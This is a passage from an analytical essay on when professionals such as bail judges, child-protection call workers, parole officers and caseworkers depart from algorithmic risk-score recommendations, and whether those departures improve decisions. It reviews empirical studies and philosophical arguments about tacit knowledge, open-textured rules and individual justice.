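The claim about over-reliance needs more caution, because an average effect can't show how often judges follow a score against the other evidence. The average could be small even if a judge copies the score on busy mornings and ignores it on quiet ones, as Brown's account suggests. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, while 79 per cent said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Taken literally, this means at least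 16 per cent of judges regularly decide in line with the recommendations without regularly agreeing with the scores. Survey answers are imprecise, but deference would produce this pattern.

Judges may also be better placed than most decision makers to depart from a recommendation. They hear from a lawyer on each side, or at least from a prosecutor, so they often have information besides the score. Unlike caseworkers, they don't have a manager counting their finished cases. Virginia's judges could reject a diversion recommendation without writing anything. Stevenson and Doleac expect recommendations to be a poor way of carrying out reforms unless departing from them carries a "meaningful penalty". Polish clerks and Spanish police faced something closer to that penalty, and they departed far less. The comparison isn't clean, since the tools and the decisions differed too, but it is a good reason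 not to apply the findings about judges to a job centre or a police station.

Pretrial officers, as well as judges, can depart from an algorithm's recommendation. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied officers who do so for personal, professional and organisational reasons. If an officer overrides the recommendation before the hearing, a judge who accepts the amended version is following the officer rather than the algorithm.

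Virginia may offer a way to test how much judges' independence matters. Its judges come up for reappointment by the legislature every eight years, and in 2009 their compliance with the guidelines became a formal part of the evaluation. Jailing a low-risk defendant still counted as compliant, so the change gave judges no new reason to follow a recommendation to divert someone from jail. Diverting someone just above the risk cut-off did not count as compliant, and would now appear on the judge's record. If judges stopped diverting these defendants after 2009 but treated those just below the cut-off as before, it would suggest that their freedom to depart had depended on their compliance not being evaluated.

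## Whether departures make decisions better or worse

Judges in Virginia rejected more than half of the recommendations to divert people from jail or prison. A judge who departs from the advice that often may be correcting its mistakes or adding her own. To find out which, researchers have to compare the results of her decisions with what would have happened if she had followed the advice, which they can't observe for many defendants.

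### Formulas against experts

Psychologists first compared experts with formulas directly. Paul Meehl published the best-known early comparison in 1954, and William Grove and colleagues reviewed the research in 2000. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites both as evidence that statistical models predict better than people, and treats the point as well established.

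These comparisons are only indirect evidence about departures. A doctor could predict worse than a formula overall and still be right in the few cases where she rejects its answer. Meehl himself acknowledged this with the example of a man whose broken leg will keep him from the cinema whatever the formula predicts.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the same sort of comparison for bail. They simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had chosen which defendants to release, and concluded that it could do substantially better than judges working alone. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that they used differences in leniency between judges and the fact that cases reach judges more or less by chance.

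Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. We know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved, so we can have the algorithm pick ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 got into trouble, the algorithm chose the ten extra defendants to jail better than the strict judge did.

That helps a court decide whether an algorithm should replace a judge, but it does not establish what the judge contributes when she sees the score and can reject it.

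### What jailed defendants would have done

Kleinberg and colleagues needed this indirect method because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns from. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluating a new system is difficult because the data come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

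*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is common wherever organisations screen people. For example, a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

Private information makes the problem worse, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). For example, a judge might see two men with identical records, release the one whose sister has offered him a room, and jail the one who has nowhere to go. If the first man turns up for his hearing, an algorithm trained on that outcome will rate the second man as equally safe because their records are identical.

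One proposed remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes from the professionals' decisions. If many of them consistently reject a certain kind of case, the researcher assumes those cases would have turned out badly. This may be a sensible way to build a tool, but it can't test whether professionals are right, because the researcher has already assumed they are right when they agree.

### One judge and 100 defendants

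Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had a score and could reject it. Their data cover 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. Defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of the total, were recommended for detention.

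The judges detained 12 per cent of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained. (People who couldn't pay their bail count as detained.) Overall they departed from the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases.

A judge may depart from the algorithm because she disagrees about who is riskier, or because she agrees but wants to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues wanted to test only disagreements about who is riskier, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 people, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

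Here is an invented judge who does that. "Misconduct" means missing court or a new arrest before the case ends.

| Defendants | Number | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, she releases them | 70 | 8 |
| Low score, she jails them | 10 | unknown |
| High score, she releases them | 10 | 4 |
| High score, she jails them | 10 | unknown |

Of the 80 people she released, 12 committed misconduct, a rate of 15 per cent. The algorithm would have released everyone in the first two rows. We know of 8 cases of misconduct among them, but the ten people she jailed could have added anything from none to ten. The algorithm's rate could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 22.5 per cent, so we can't tell whether it is higher or lower than hers.

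This uncertainty is just as large in the real data. Angelova and colleagues calculated that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The other judges' cases provide the missing information. The court runs day and night and judges rotate through its shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less by chance. Different judges therefore see comparable groups of defendants, even though they treat them differently.

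Now take only defendants with low scores. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent of them see misconduct in 10.5 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 11.5 per cent. If we draw a line through these points and extend it to a judge who releases everybody, we get 12.5 per cent. That is 10 of the 80 people with low scores, so 2 of the 10 whom our judge jailed would have got into trouble. The difference between her and the algorithm is

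$$\frac{12}{80}-\frac{10}{80}=0.025$$

Her departures from the algorithm's advice raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. In effect, she replaced ten people, two of whom would have committed misconduct, with ten others, four of whom did.

Another judge might release the 90 people with the lowest scores. She also departs from the recommendation, in ten cases, but she ranks people exactly as the algorithm does. The method compares her with the algorithm at the same release rate, 90 per cent, so she performs equally well and her leniency doesn't count against her.

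Angelova and colleagues repeated the extrapolation for a series of cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used. They then estimated what share of the judges really had higher or lower misconduct rates than the algorithm at the same release rate. They had to allow for chance, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

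On average, the judges' departures raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. About 69 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1).

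The 2.4 points come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues give the same shares of 90 and 10 per cent in the abstract of the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

These differences between judges probably aren't just luck. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did badly in the first half tended to do badly in the second. The algorithm was a fairly simple points system like the Public Safety Assessment. A machine learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than that model.

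Neither years of experience nor how often a judge departed from the advice made a measurable difference to how well judges did. The result on experience is a problem for defending professional judgment as the product of experience. Of the eight characteristics tested, only a past in law enforcement predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but with eight characteristics tested, one result of this strength could easily be chance.

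In Dane County, the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. But she could be one of the 10 per cent of judges who do better than an algorithm, and the comparison did not hold the release rate fixed.

### What the better judges did with private information

In the notation from the opening section, a judge's decision depends on the record $X$, her private information $U$ and noise $\varepsilon$. Angelova and colleagues tried to find out which of these separates good judges from bad ones.

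They divided the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups, but these labels need some care because the estimates for individual judges were so imprecise. A judge counted as low-skill if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90 per cent. Everyone else counted as high-skill, including judges who may well have been slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the high-skill judges beat the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points, and the low-skill judges did worse by 3.5.

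Both groups used the record in much the same way. They departed from the recommendation about equally often and at similar scores. Angelova and colleagues built a separate formula to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts the algorithm had. The two formulas performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm.

High-skill judges made better decisions than an imitation of themselves that applied their usual habits to the recorded facts alone, so whatever they added to the record helped. Low-skill judges did worse than their imitations, so they would have made better decisions by following their usual habits and ignoring everything outside the record.

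Low-skill judges were less likely than other judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

Low-skill judges also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for homicide, rape or another serious violent crime while out awaiting trial. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts (standard error 2.2), while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white defendants, and misconduct among the people released did not measurably fall.

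This is a clear example of $\varepsilon$, since one defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant's risk. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the judges still had the violent case in mind. Fear of blame could have the same effect, if seeing what a released defendant can do makes a judge worry about being named in the press.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on demographic facts such as race. The sample is small, but the answers fit the court records, in which low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail and high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.

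Judges in this city had little chance to learn from meeting the defendant, which is the source of knowledge that critics of algorithms usually have in mind. They generally decided from the written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked a question. Much of the useful private information was in a part of the report that the algorithm didn't use. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges who listen to defendants at length, and it suggests that adding a few facts to the formula would remove part of the better judges' advantage.

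### Doubts about the comparison

The result depends on extending the line to defendants nobody released, and a rough check shows how delicate this is. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released got into trouble. The extrapolation puts misconduct at 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone. The jailed defendants must then account for the difference:

$$\frac{14.7-0.83\times 15.9}{0.17}\approx 9$$

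On this estimate, about 9 per cent of the people the judges jailed would have got into trouble if released, compared with 16 per cent of the people they did release, so the judges were jailing the wrong people. But if the estimate of 14.7 per cent for all defendants is too low by one standard error (1.0), the figure for jailed defendants rises to 15 per cent, and if it is too low by two, the figure rises to 21 per cent. Extrapolating with a curve instead of a straight line gives 13.5 per cent for all defendants and about 2 per cent for jailed defendants, which is hard to believe.

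The comparison with random release relies on this estimate, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison with the algorithm. At lower cut-offs, some judges released nearly everyone, so the line doesn't have to extend as far. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only to the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, they still found that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

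The misconduct rate can mislead because it covers only the people a judge releases. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would have lowered the city's rate from 15.9 to 14.7 per cent. But the number of defendants committing misconduct would have risen from about 13 in every 100 to about 15, because more of them would have been free.

The study also treats each defendant's risk as fixed. If drug treatment or supervision keeps people out of trouble, some of the better judges' success may come from arranging these after release rather than from choosing whom to release. That would still be a good use of discretion, but it is a different skill from prediction.

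The most serious objection is that judges may have had other aims. A judge who releases a riskier man so that he can keep his job will look like a poor predictor in these data even if she estimated his risk accurately.

Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in this city may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. They also tested whether judges were pursuing other aims. To allow for judges who cared mainly about serious crime rather than missed hearings, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Some judges may have been trying to be fairer to non-white defendants. About a third had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among people who were equally likely to commit misconduct, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. In separate analyses by race, age, education and seriousness of the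 charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

This makes it unlikely that favouring one of those groups explains the result. It can't rule out aims that vary from person to person, such as keeping a particular mother with her children. Under the city's law, her release is a mistake if she is riskier than someone the judge jailed, but people who think the law is too narrow may disagree.

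Angelova and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once. We can't use it to determine whether Virginia's judges were right to protect young defendants.

Even in bail, making judges follow the advice more often may not help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, the same researchers found that misconduct hardly changed when judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain. We might have expected misconduct to fall if releasing those high-risk people had mostly been a mistake.

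### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A software fault in Pennsylvania created a rare test of whether professionals depart from advice when it is wrong. Allegheny County's child-protection hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021)). For each report, a call worker decides whether to send it for investigation ("screen it in") or screen it out.

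Since August 2016, workers have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them. Two models use the county's records to estimate the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home and the chance that someone will report the family again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the software marks the case as a mandatory screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

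The county later discovered that the software had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs, because database queries were returning zeros for things that had happened, such as earlier contact with public services. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some errors were large enough to put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory line. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the workers should have seen.

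Suppose two calls both show a score of 10, which is correct for the first, but the second should show 17. A worker who relies only on the displayed score should be equally likely to send either call for investigation. If she is more likely to send the second, she must be using other information.

Workers' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even if that meant asking a supervisor. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they used their experience and information from outside the score to screen in cases with misleadingly low scores.

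This is good evidence that staff do not simply follow the software's advice. In the Polish job centres, by contrast, clerks hardly ever changed a profile. The American workers had the caller's account and could check the same administrative records as the software, so they had a fair chance of spotting a history that the faulty query had missed.

The study is weaker evidence that departures improve decisions. It treats a score as wrong if it differs from what the formula should have shown, and it measures how closely workers' decisions tracked the correct score. Workers might have done just as well, or better, by following a score without errors. Part of the gap between the two scores was also unrelated to the fault. The county's information about a family, such as which adult was responsible, can change as a case develops. An investigation could itself produce such changes, and the recalculated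 score would then reflect facts that the worker could not have known when she took the call.

The score was never supposed to decide cases by itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker who fully trusts the score may still depart from it because investigators have recently looked into the same family or the call describes an immediate danger.

A study of sentencing in Maryland examined cases where human errors had led to wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient. People may therefore catch errors in one direction better than in the other, and a test that combines all the errors would not show this difference.

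### Hiring managers and doctors

Outside the courts, the evidence on departures is mixed. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied managers who received recommendations about job applicants. According to Angelova and colleagues, the managers who most often departed from the recommendations made worse hires. A firm could use this finding to question managers with high departure rates. Doing the same with the bail judges would be a mistake, since those who departed often were no worse than the rest.

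Doctors face a similar choice when a medical guideline seems wrong for a patient, although guidelines aren't algorithms in the same sense. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and found that measurable differences in how much patients stood to gain did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

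By contrast, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Doctors presumably don't intend to harm their own families, so they may know when a guideline doesn't fit. But they may also just be overconfident, and their expertise alone doesn't show that their departures worked.

Radiologists can have useful information that an image-reading algorithm lacks, such as the patient's history. In an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make their decisions more accurate on average unless they also received this kind of contextual information. Like the bail study, the experiment suggests that having a person check the algorithm helps little if she has nothing useful to add.

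### Stricter supervision in Georgia

Parole officers in Georgia seem to do much better than the bail judges. An algorithm gives each person leaving prison on parole a score from 1 to 10. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. The officer can choose a stricter or more lenient level.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) counted new arrests over three years among 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of the cut-offs. Officers followed the recommendation for 74 per cent of them, were stricter for 15 per cent and were more lenient for 11 per cent.

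When officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, the arrest rate was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than when they followed the recommendation, depending on which factors the researchers adjusted for. When they chose more lenient supervision, the rate was about the same as when they followed the advice. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers identify people who benefit from stricter supervision and can safely relax it for others. Powell works for the state agency that supervises parolees.

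Officers did not depart from the advice at random. Assamidanov and Powell emphasise that officers were randomly assigned to parolees, but their main calculation compares parolees whose officer departed from the advice with those whose officer didn't, and random assignment doesn't make those two groups alike. They argue that any bias works against their finding, because officers are stricter with people they consider more dangerous.

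The study's own figures give reason to doubt this. The people who got stricter supervision were more likely to have a violent past, but they were about a year older and had fewer earlier arrests for drugs and property crime. The study counts any new arrest, including for a misdemeanour, and people like these may be arrested less often whoever supervises them. A man who served a long sentence for one violent crime can alarm his parole officer yet be less likely to shoplift than someone with ten arrests.

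Even if the effect is real, stricter supervision might reduce arrests for everybody, in which case officers could get the same improvement by choosing people at random. To show that officers choose well, the researchers would need to find that stricter supervision reduces arrests more among the people officers select than among similar people they don't.

The result for lenient departures may be more useful to an agency with too few staff. With all the adjustments, the estimated arrest rate is 1.1 points lower, and the margin of error makes a rise of much more than 1 point unlikely. If the groups were comparable, officers saved supervision time with little or no increase in arrests. The result could also mean that the choice between the two supervision levels doesn't matter much for people close to a cut-off.

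### When departures are limited

If many departures are mistakes, an organisation might limit how many each person can make. Often a limit already exists, because supervisors get impatient or there are only so many places to give away. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) worked out in *Budgeting Discretion* how a caseworker should use a fixed number of departures when she doesn't know what cases will come next.

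Her best strategy is to depart only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the departure for later. Imagine she has one departure left. In half of her cases the recommendation is already the best choice, so departing gains nothing. In a quarter of them departing would gain 2 points of welfare, and in another quarter it would gain 14. The average case is worth

$$0.25\times 2+0.25\times 14=4$$

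With two cases to go, she should depart in the first only if she would gain at least 4, since that is what she can expect from the second. With three cases to go, she can afford to be more demanding. If she saves the departure, there is a one-in-four chance that the next case is worth 14. Otherwise she waits for the last one and expects 4:

$$0.25\times 14+0.75\times 4=6.5$$

So a departure that would gain 5 is worth making with two cases left but not with three.

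Multiplying every gain by ten would also multiply these limits by ten, so she would depart exactly as often as before, as Pokharel and colleagues prove for a wide class of cases. Her departure rate depends instead on how unequal the gains are. If a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, she should wait for them, but if the gains are all similar, she may as well use her departures early. Two caseworkers with the same departure rate could therefore be doing very different amounts of good.

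The model assumes that the caseworker knows how much each departure would help and never makes one that does harm. This is false for most of the bail judges. A limit might still help them if they saved their departures for the cases where they had the best reasons. But in Sele and Chugunova's online experiment, people were less likely to correct an algorithm's least accurate recommendations, so a limit could also prevent departures that would have improved decisions.

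Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. The researchers had to reconstruct the standard rule from the records using decision trees, and they counted any decision that didn't fit it as a departure. Caseworkers departed from the rule in favour of a service more often when people had recently left it and freed places. Departures were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, as we would expect if caseworkers were using up an allowance. Staff rotas and the timing of new arrivals could produce the same pattern, and the researchers call these findings descriptive. The records don't show whether the departures left households better off.

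Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit everyone, because a limit on departures that prevents most judges from making decisions worse would also prevent the best judges from improving them. Leaving the final decision only to judges who do better than the algorithm would require identifying them, and the estimates were too imprecise to do so reliably, even with more than three years of data and an average of about 600 cases per judge.

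## The claim that not all decisions can be coded

Bail judges are fairly easy to compare with a formula, because their decisions have one main purpose and the court learns whether the people they release turn up. Many other decisions about people are harder to check, and defenders of professional judgment often say that some of them cannot be coded.

The claim that not all decisions can be coded is a weak basis for predicting, as some people do, that professional judgment will survive, because an institution can code a decision badly and use the result anyway. The Polish questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, but the software still gave homeless people a profile. Judgment has also survived where coding was easy. Virginia's rule for diverting offenders from prison was a simple cut-off, and judges rejected it more often than not. The modest effects that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report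 don't support the prediction either, because most of those judges were free to depart from the advice, which could explain their independence whether or not their decisions can be coded.

Others use the claim to demand that institutions leave certain decisions to people. This demand is harder to dismiss, and its merit depends largely on what "cannot be coded" means. The phrase can mean that nobody can write down the rules, that software can't learn to make the decision from past cases, or that a person ought to decide even if software could. Nobody has managed to write rules for recognising a friend's face, but software learns to recognise faces from photographs. And a country might want its president to decide on pardons herself, even if a program could predict every decision she would make.

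### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, who helped convince psychologists that formulas usually predict better than experts, also made the best-known argument for overruling a formula. In *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), he imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick to the equation, which has no term for broken legs because nobody in his 750 past cases had one. He doesn't need data on broken legs because he knows that they stop people getting about, which going to the cinema requires.

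The obvious reply is to add a question about broken legs. That deals with the professor, but not with the man whose child has a fever or whose car won't start. Suppose there are 200 kinds of decisive fact, and each turns up independently in one case in 5,000. The chance that a case has at least one of them is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{5000}\right)^{200}\approx 0.04$$

So 4 per cent of cases are exceptional, although each kind of exception is very rare. About 172 of the 200 kinds would never appear in 750 past cases. A Polish clerk using a form that covered all 200 would need more than an hour per interview, at 20 seconds a question, and would find no exception in 96 interviews out of 100.

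More data make rarity less of a problem. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment had 750,000 observations, in which each of these facts would appear about 150 times. But a computer can learn from those cases only if somebody recorded the fact, and court databases probably don't have a column for children with a fever.

The argument still justifies letting professionals act on a fact that anyone would recognise as decisive, but it doesn't justify departing from the advice because a case feels unusual. Meehl thought people should overrule a formula when the situation was as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". Only about 10 per cent of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, and many of the others were probably treating much weaker evidence as decisive.

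### Knowing more than one can tell

The sociologist can say why the broken leg matters, but people can't always explain what they know. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how.

Polanyi considered the objection that witnesses may be able to tell what they know, since they can put together a suspect's face for the police from a collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He answered that a witness still has to match the nose she remembers to one in the collection, and she can't say how she does that.

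The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar point against artificial intelligence. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people become experts. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her to. Later she listens to the engine as well, and eventually she changes gear without thinking. The Dreyfuses argued that if a programmer asks an expert for her rules, the expert will recall the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses, so a program that follows those rules won't perform like an expert.

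This was a good argument against the "expert systems" of the time, which programmers wrote after interviewing specialists, but it is a poor one against software that learns from examples. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, explains how a neural network learns to recognise cats. People feed it a very large number of images. For each small patch of an image, the network multiplies the numbers that describe the patch by a set of weights and adds up the results. Further layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, and the last layer gives a degree of confidence that the picture shows a cat. When the answer is wrong, a procedure called back-propagation works backwards from the error and adjusts each weight a little. Nobody has to state what a cat looks like. Much the same technique now recognises human faces, Polanyi's own example.

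A computer may be able to predict what an expert would predict even if she can't state her rule. Suppose a probation officer can tell from how a man talks about his brother that he will steal cars again, but has no idea how she knows. If the probation service recorded its interviews and tracked later arrests, software might find the pattern. It can't do so without recordings, so the obstacle is again a lack of recorded data.

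The officer's feeling may also be wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuitions only where events are regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. Chess players, whom the Dreyfuses also discussed, find out within hours whether they played well. Bail judges get no such feedback on the people they jail, and the less accurate judges did worse because they used information outside the record. That information presumably included many things they felt sure about but couldn't have explained.

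### Vehicles in the park

Judges and caseworkers also have to apply rules that other people wrote. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a child's electric toy car is one. A dictionary won't settle this, and the people who made the rule never thought about it.

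Hart called this the "open texture" of law and gave two reasons for it. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully settled their aims either. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, nobody has decided how much peace there to give up for children who want to drive one.

Hart added that if the world had only a finite number of features and we knew them all, we could make a rule in advance for every case. He called this "a world fit for 'mechanical' jurisprudence". The Public Safety Assessment creates these conditions on a small scale by using only nine facts, each with a few permitted answers. Its formula always gives an answer because the scoring sheet cannot record anything unforeseen.

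Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives an example from Belgium, where migrants can apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify the application. The term is broad enough for officials to accept circumstances that nobody had foreseen, but a programmer would need to list the circumstances in advance and so would leave these out.

Indiana had a similar problem after it launched a plan in 2006 to automate eligibility checks for food stamps and other welfare programmes. Claimants who refused to cooperate lost their benefits, and the new system counted even a missed phone call from a caseworker as a refusal. Any caseworker could have told a missed call from a refusal, but couldn't easily correct the result.

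Officials can be just as rigid without a computer, however. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents owed the entire amount of any recovery under the law. Tax officials took this to mean that parents who couldn't prove part of their costs had to repay the whole year's benefits, even if they had acted in good faith. Smuha argues that software made the problem worse, but people had chosen that interpretation.

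When officials do use the freedom that a vague term gives them, they often disagree, as the Swedish debt officers did. A migrant with unusual circumstances may prefer an official's judgment to a list, but whether she gets her permit may then depend on which official handles her case.

Some absurd results come from mistakes in a formula rather than from open texture. Smuha also describes a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for disabled adults. It cut a person's budget by $8,095 for an additional neurological impairment and by $5,715 for a high level of need for help with eating. Needing help with eating is not a vague concept, and either a caseworker or a programmer who checked which numbers were negative would have seen at once that these cuts were backwards.

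A stronger reply to Hart is that software can learn how officials use a vague term without being given a definition. A program could study thousands of past decisions about "exceptional circumstances" and estimate how officials would decide the next one. Lucy describes a study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that claimed to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 79 per cent, using words and short phrases from the court's judgments. This was easier than predicting rulings from the raw evidence, because the program worked from the judges' own account of each case.

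Prediction may work well enough in the clear cases, which Hart thought were the great majority, but it can't settle the case of the toy car. If nobody has decided a case like it, past decisions don't contain an answer. Somebody has to choose between the children and the people who want quiet, and any answer a program gives is a new rule. This part of Hart's argument still holds as an argument about who has the authority to settle open questions. It doesn't cover many everyday decisions, though. Lucy's defence of human judges is about hard cases in appeal courts, and few bail hearings raise a question that no court has faced before.

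### Several aims and one sentence

The park rule involves a choice between peace and play, but criminal courts have more aims to reconcile. Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, list the aims that American sentencing systems share, though with different emphasis: protecting the community, deterring the offender, deterring other people, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score predicts only reoffending, which has little to do with how much punishment someone deserves. Virginia's judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores for roughly this reason.

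Bagaric and Wolf reply that a computer could take all these aims into account, and more openly than a judge does. They consider sentencing especially suitable because the facts are settled by then, so nobody has to work out whether a witness is lying.

Here is a very simple version. Let $r$ be an offender's risk of reoffending and $b$ his blameworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $w$ be the weight on risk. The formula for his prison term is

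$$\text{months}=24\,\big[\,w\,r+(1-w)\,b\,\big]$$

A 20-year-old thief has a risk of 0.8 and a blameworthiness of 0.4, and a 40-year-old accomplice has a risk of 0.3 and a blameworthiness of 0.7. If the weight on risk, $w$, is 0.3, the younger man gets 12.5 months and the older man 13.9. If $w$ is 0.7, the younger man gets 16.3 months and the older man 10.1. The younger man gets the longer sentence whenever $w$ is above 0.375.

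A judge who sentences both men also has to decide how much weight to give risk, but she never has to state it as a number. Once the formula is public, anyone can argue about the weight $w$. A decision with conflicting aims can therefore still be coded.

Multiple aims make it hard to agree on the code. Politicians can all vote for a list of aims if nobody has to rank them, and some may support the law for that reason. The right weights may also vary from case to case. Rehabilitation might matter a great deal for a man who is three months from finishing an apprenticeship and hardly at all for one who has finished. Designers can add a term for apprenticeships, but if they keep adding terms for such details, they will eventually need a form with 200 questions.

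The US federal sentencing guidelines already use an open weighting of this sort. In their sentencing table, a crime at level 15 carries 18 to 24 months for a first offender and 41 to 51 months for someone with the longest criminal record, so anyone can see how much past convictions add. Judges no longer have to follow the table, and in each year from 2014 to 2016 fewer than half of federal sentences fell within its ranges. Prosecutors asked for some of those departures, but courts didn't treat the published weights as final.

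Bagaric and Wolf themselves call such sentencing tables a key cause of mass incarceration in the United States, which imprisons people at more than five times the average rate of other developed countries. They hope that a move to computers would lead legislators to rethink what sentencing is for, as the move to tables did. That precedent weakens their case at least as much as it supports it, because the earlier rethinking put community protection first and produced the long sentences they object to. Publishing the weights used in sentencing makes them easier to criticise, but they can still be bad.

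### A decision about one person

A defendant could accept the formula's weights and still object that it describes people like him, not him individually. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) examines the idea behind this objection. Binns calls it individual justice, the principle that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can serve this principle in any meaningful way. A more accurate score wouldn't help, because it would still generalise from previous cases.

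The European Union's Court of Justice defended something close to individual justice in a case that Smuha recounts. An authority had rejected an application for protection from indiscriminate violence in an armed conflict, based on the number of casualties in the area divided by its population. The court cautioned against using a single number in place of a full assessment of the applicant's circumstances.

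No algorithmic system made that decision, so the case also supports the best reply to Binns, that human decision makers may not really consider each person individually. Polish clerks had about five minutes for each interview, and Kentucky's bail judges never met the defendants.

Even a judge with plenty of time has to generalise. If she trusts a man because he answers directly, she is relying on what she has learned from other people who did. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that seemingly individual assessments usually depend on generalisations too. A judge who ignored every other case would also be unable to treat like cases alike.

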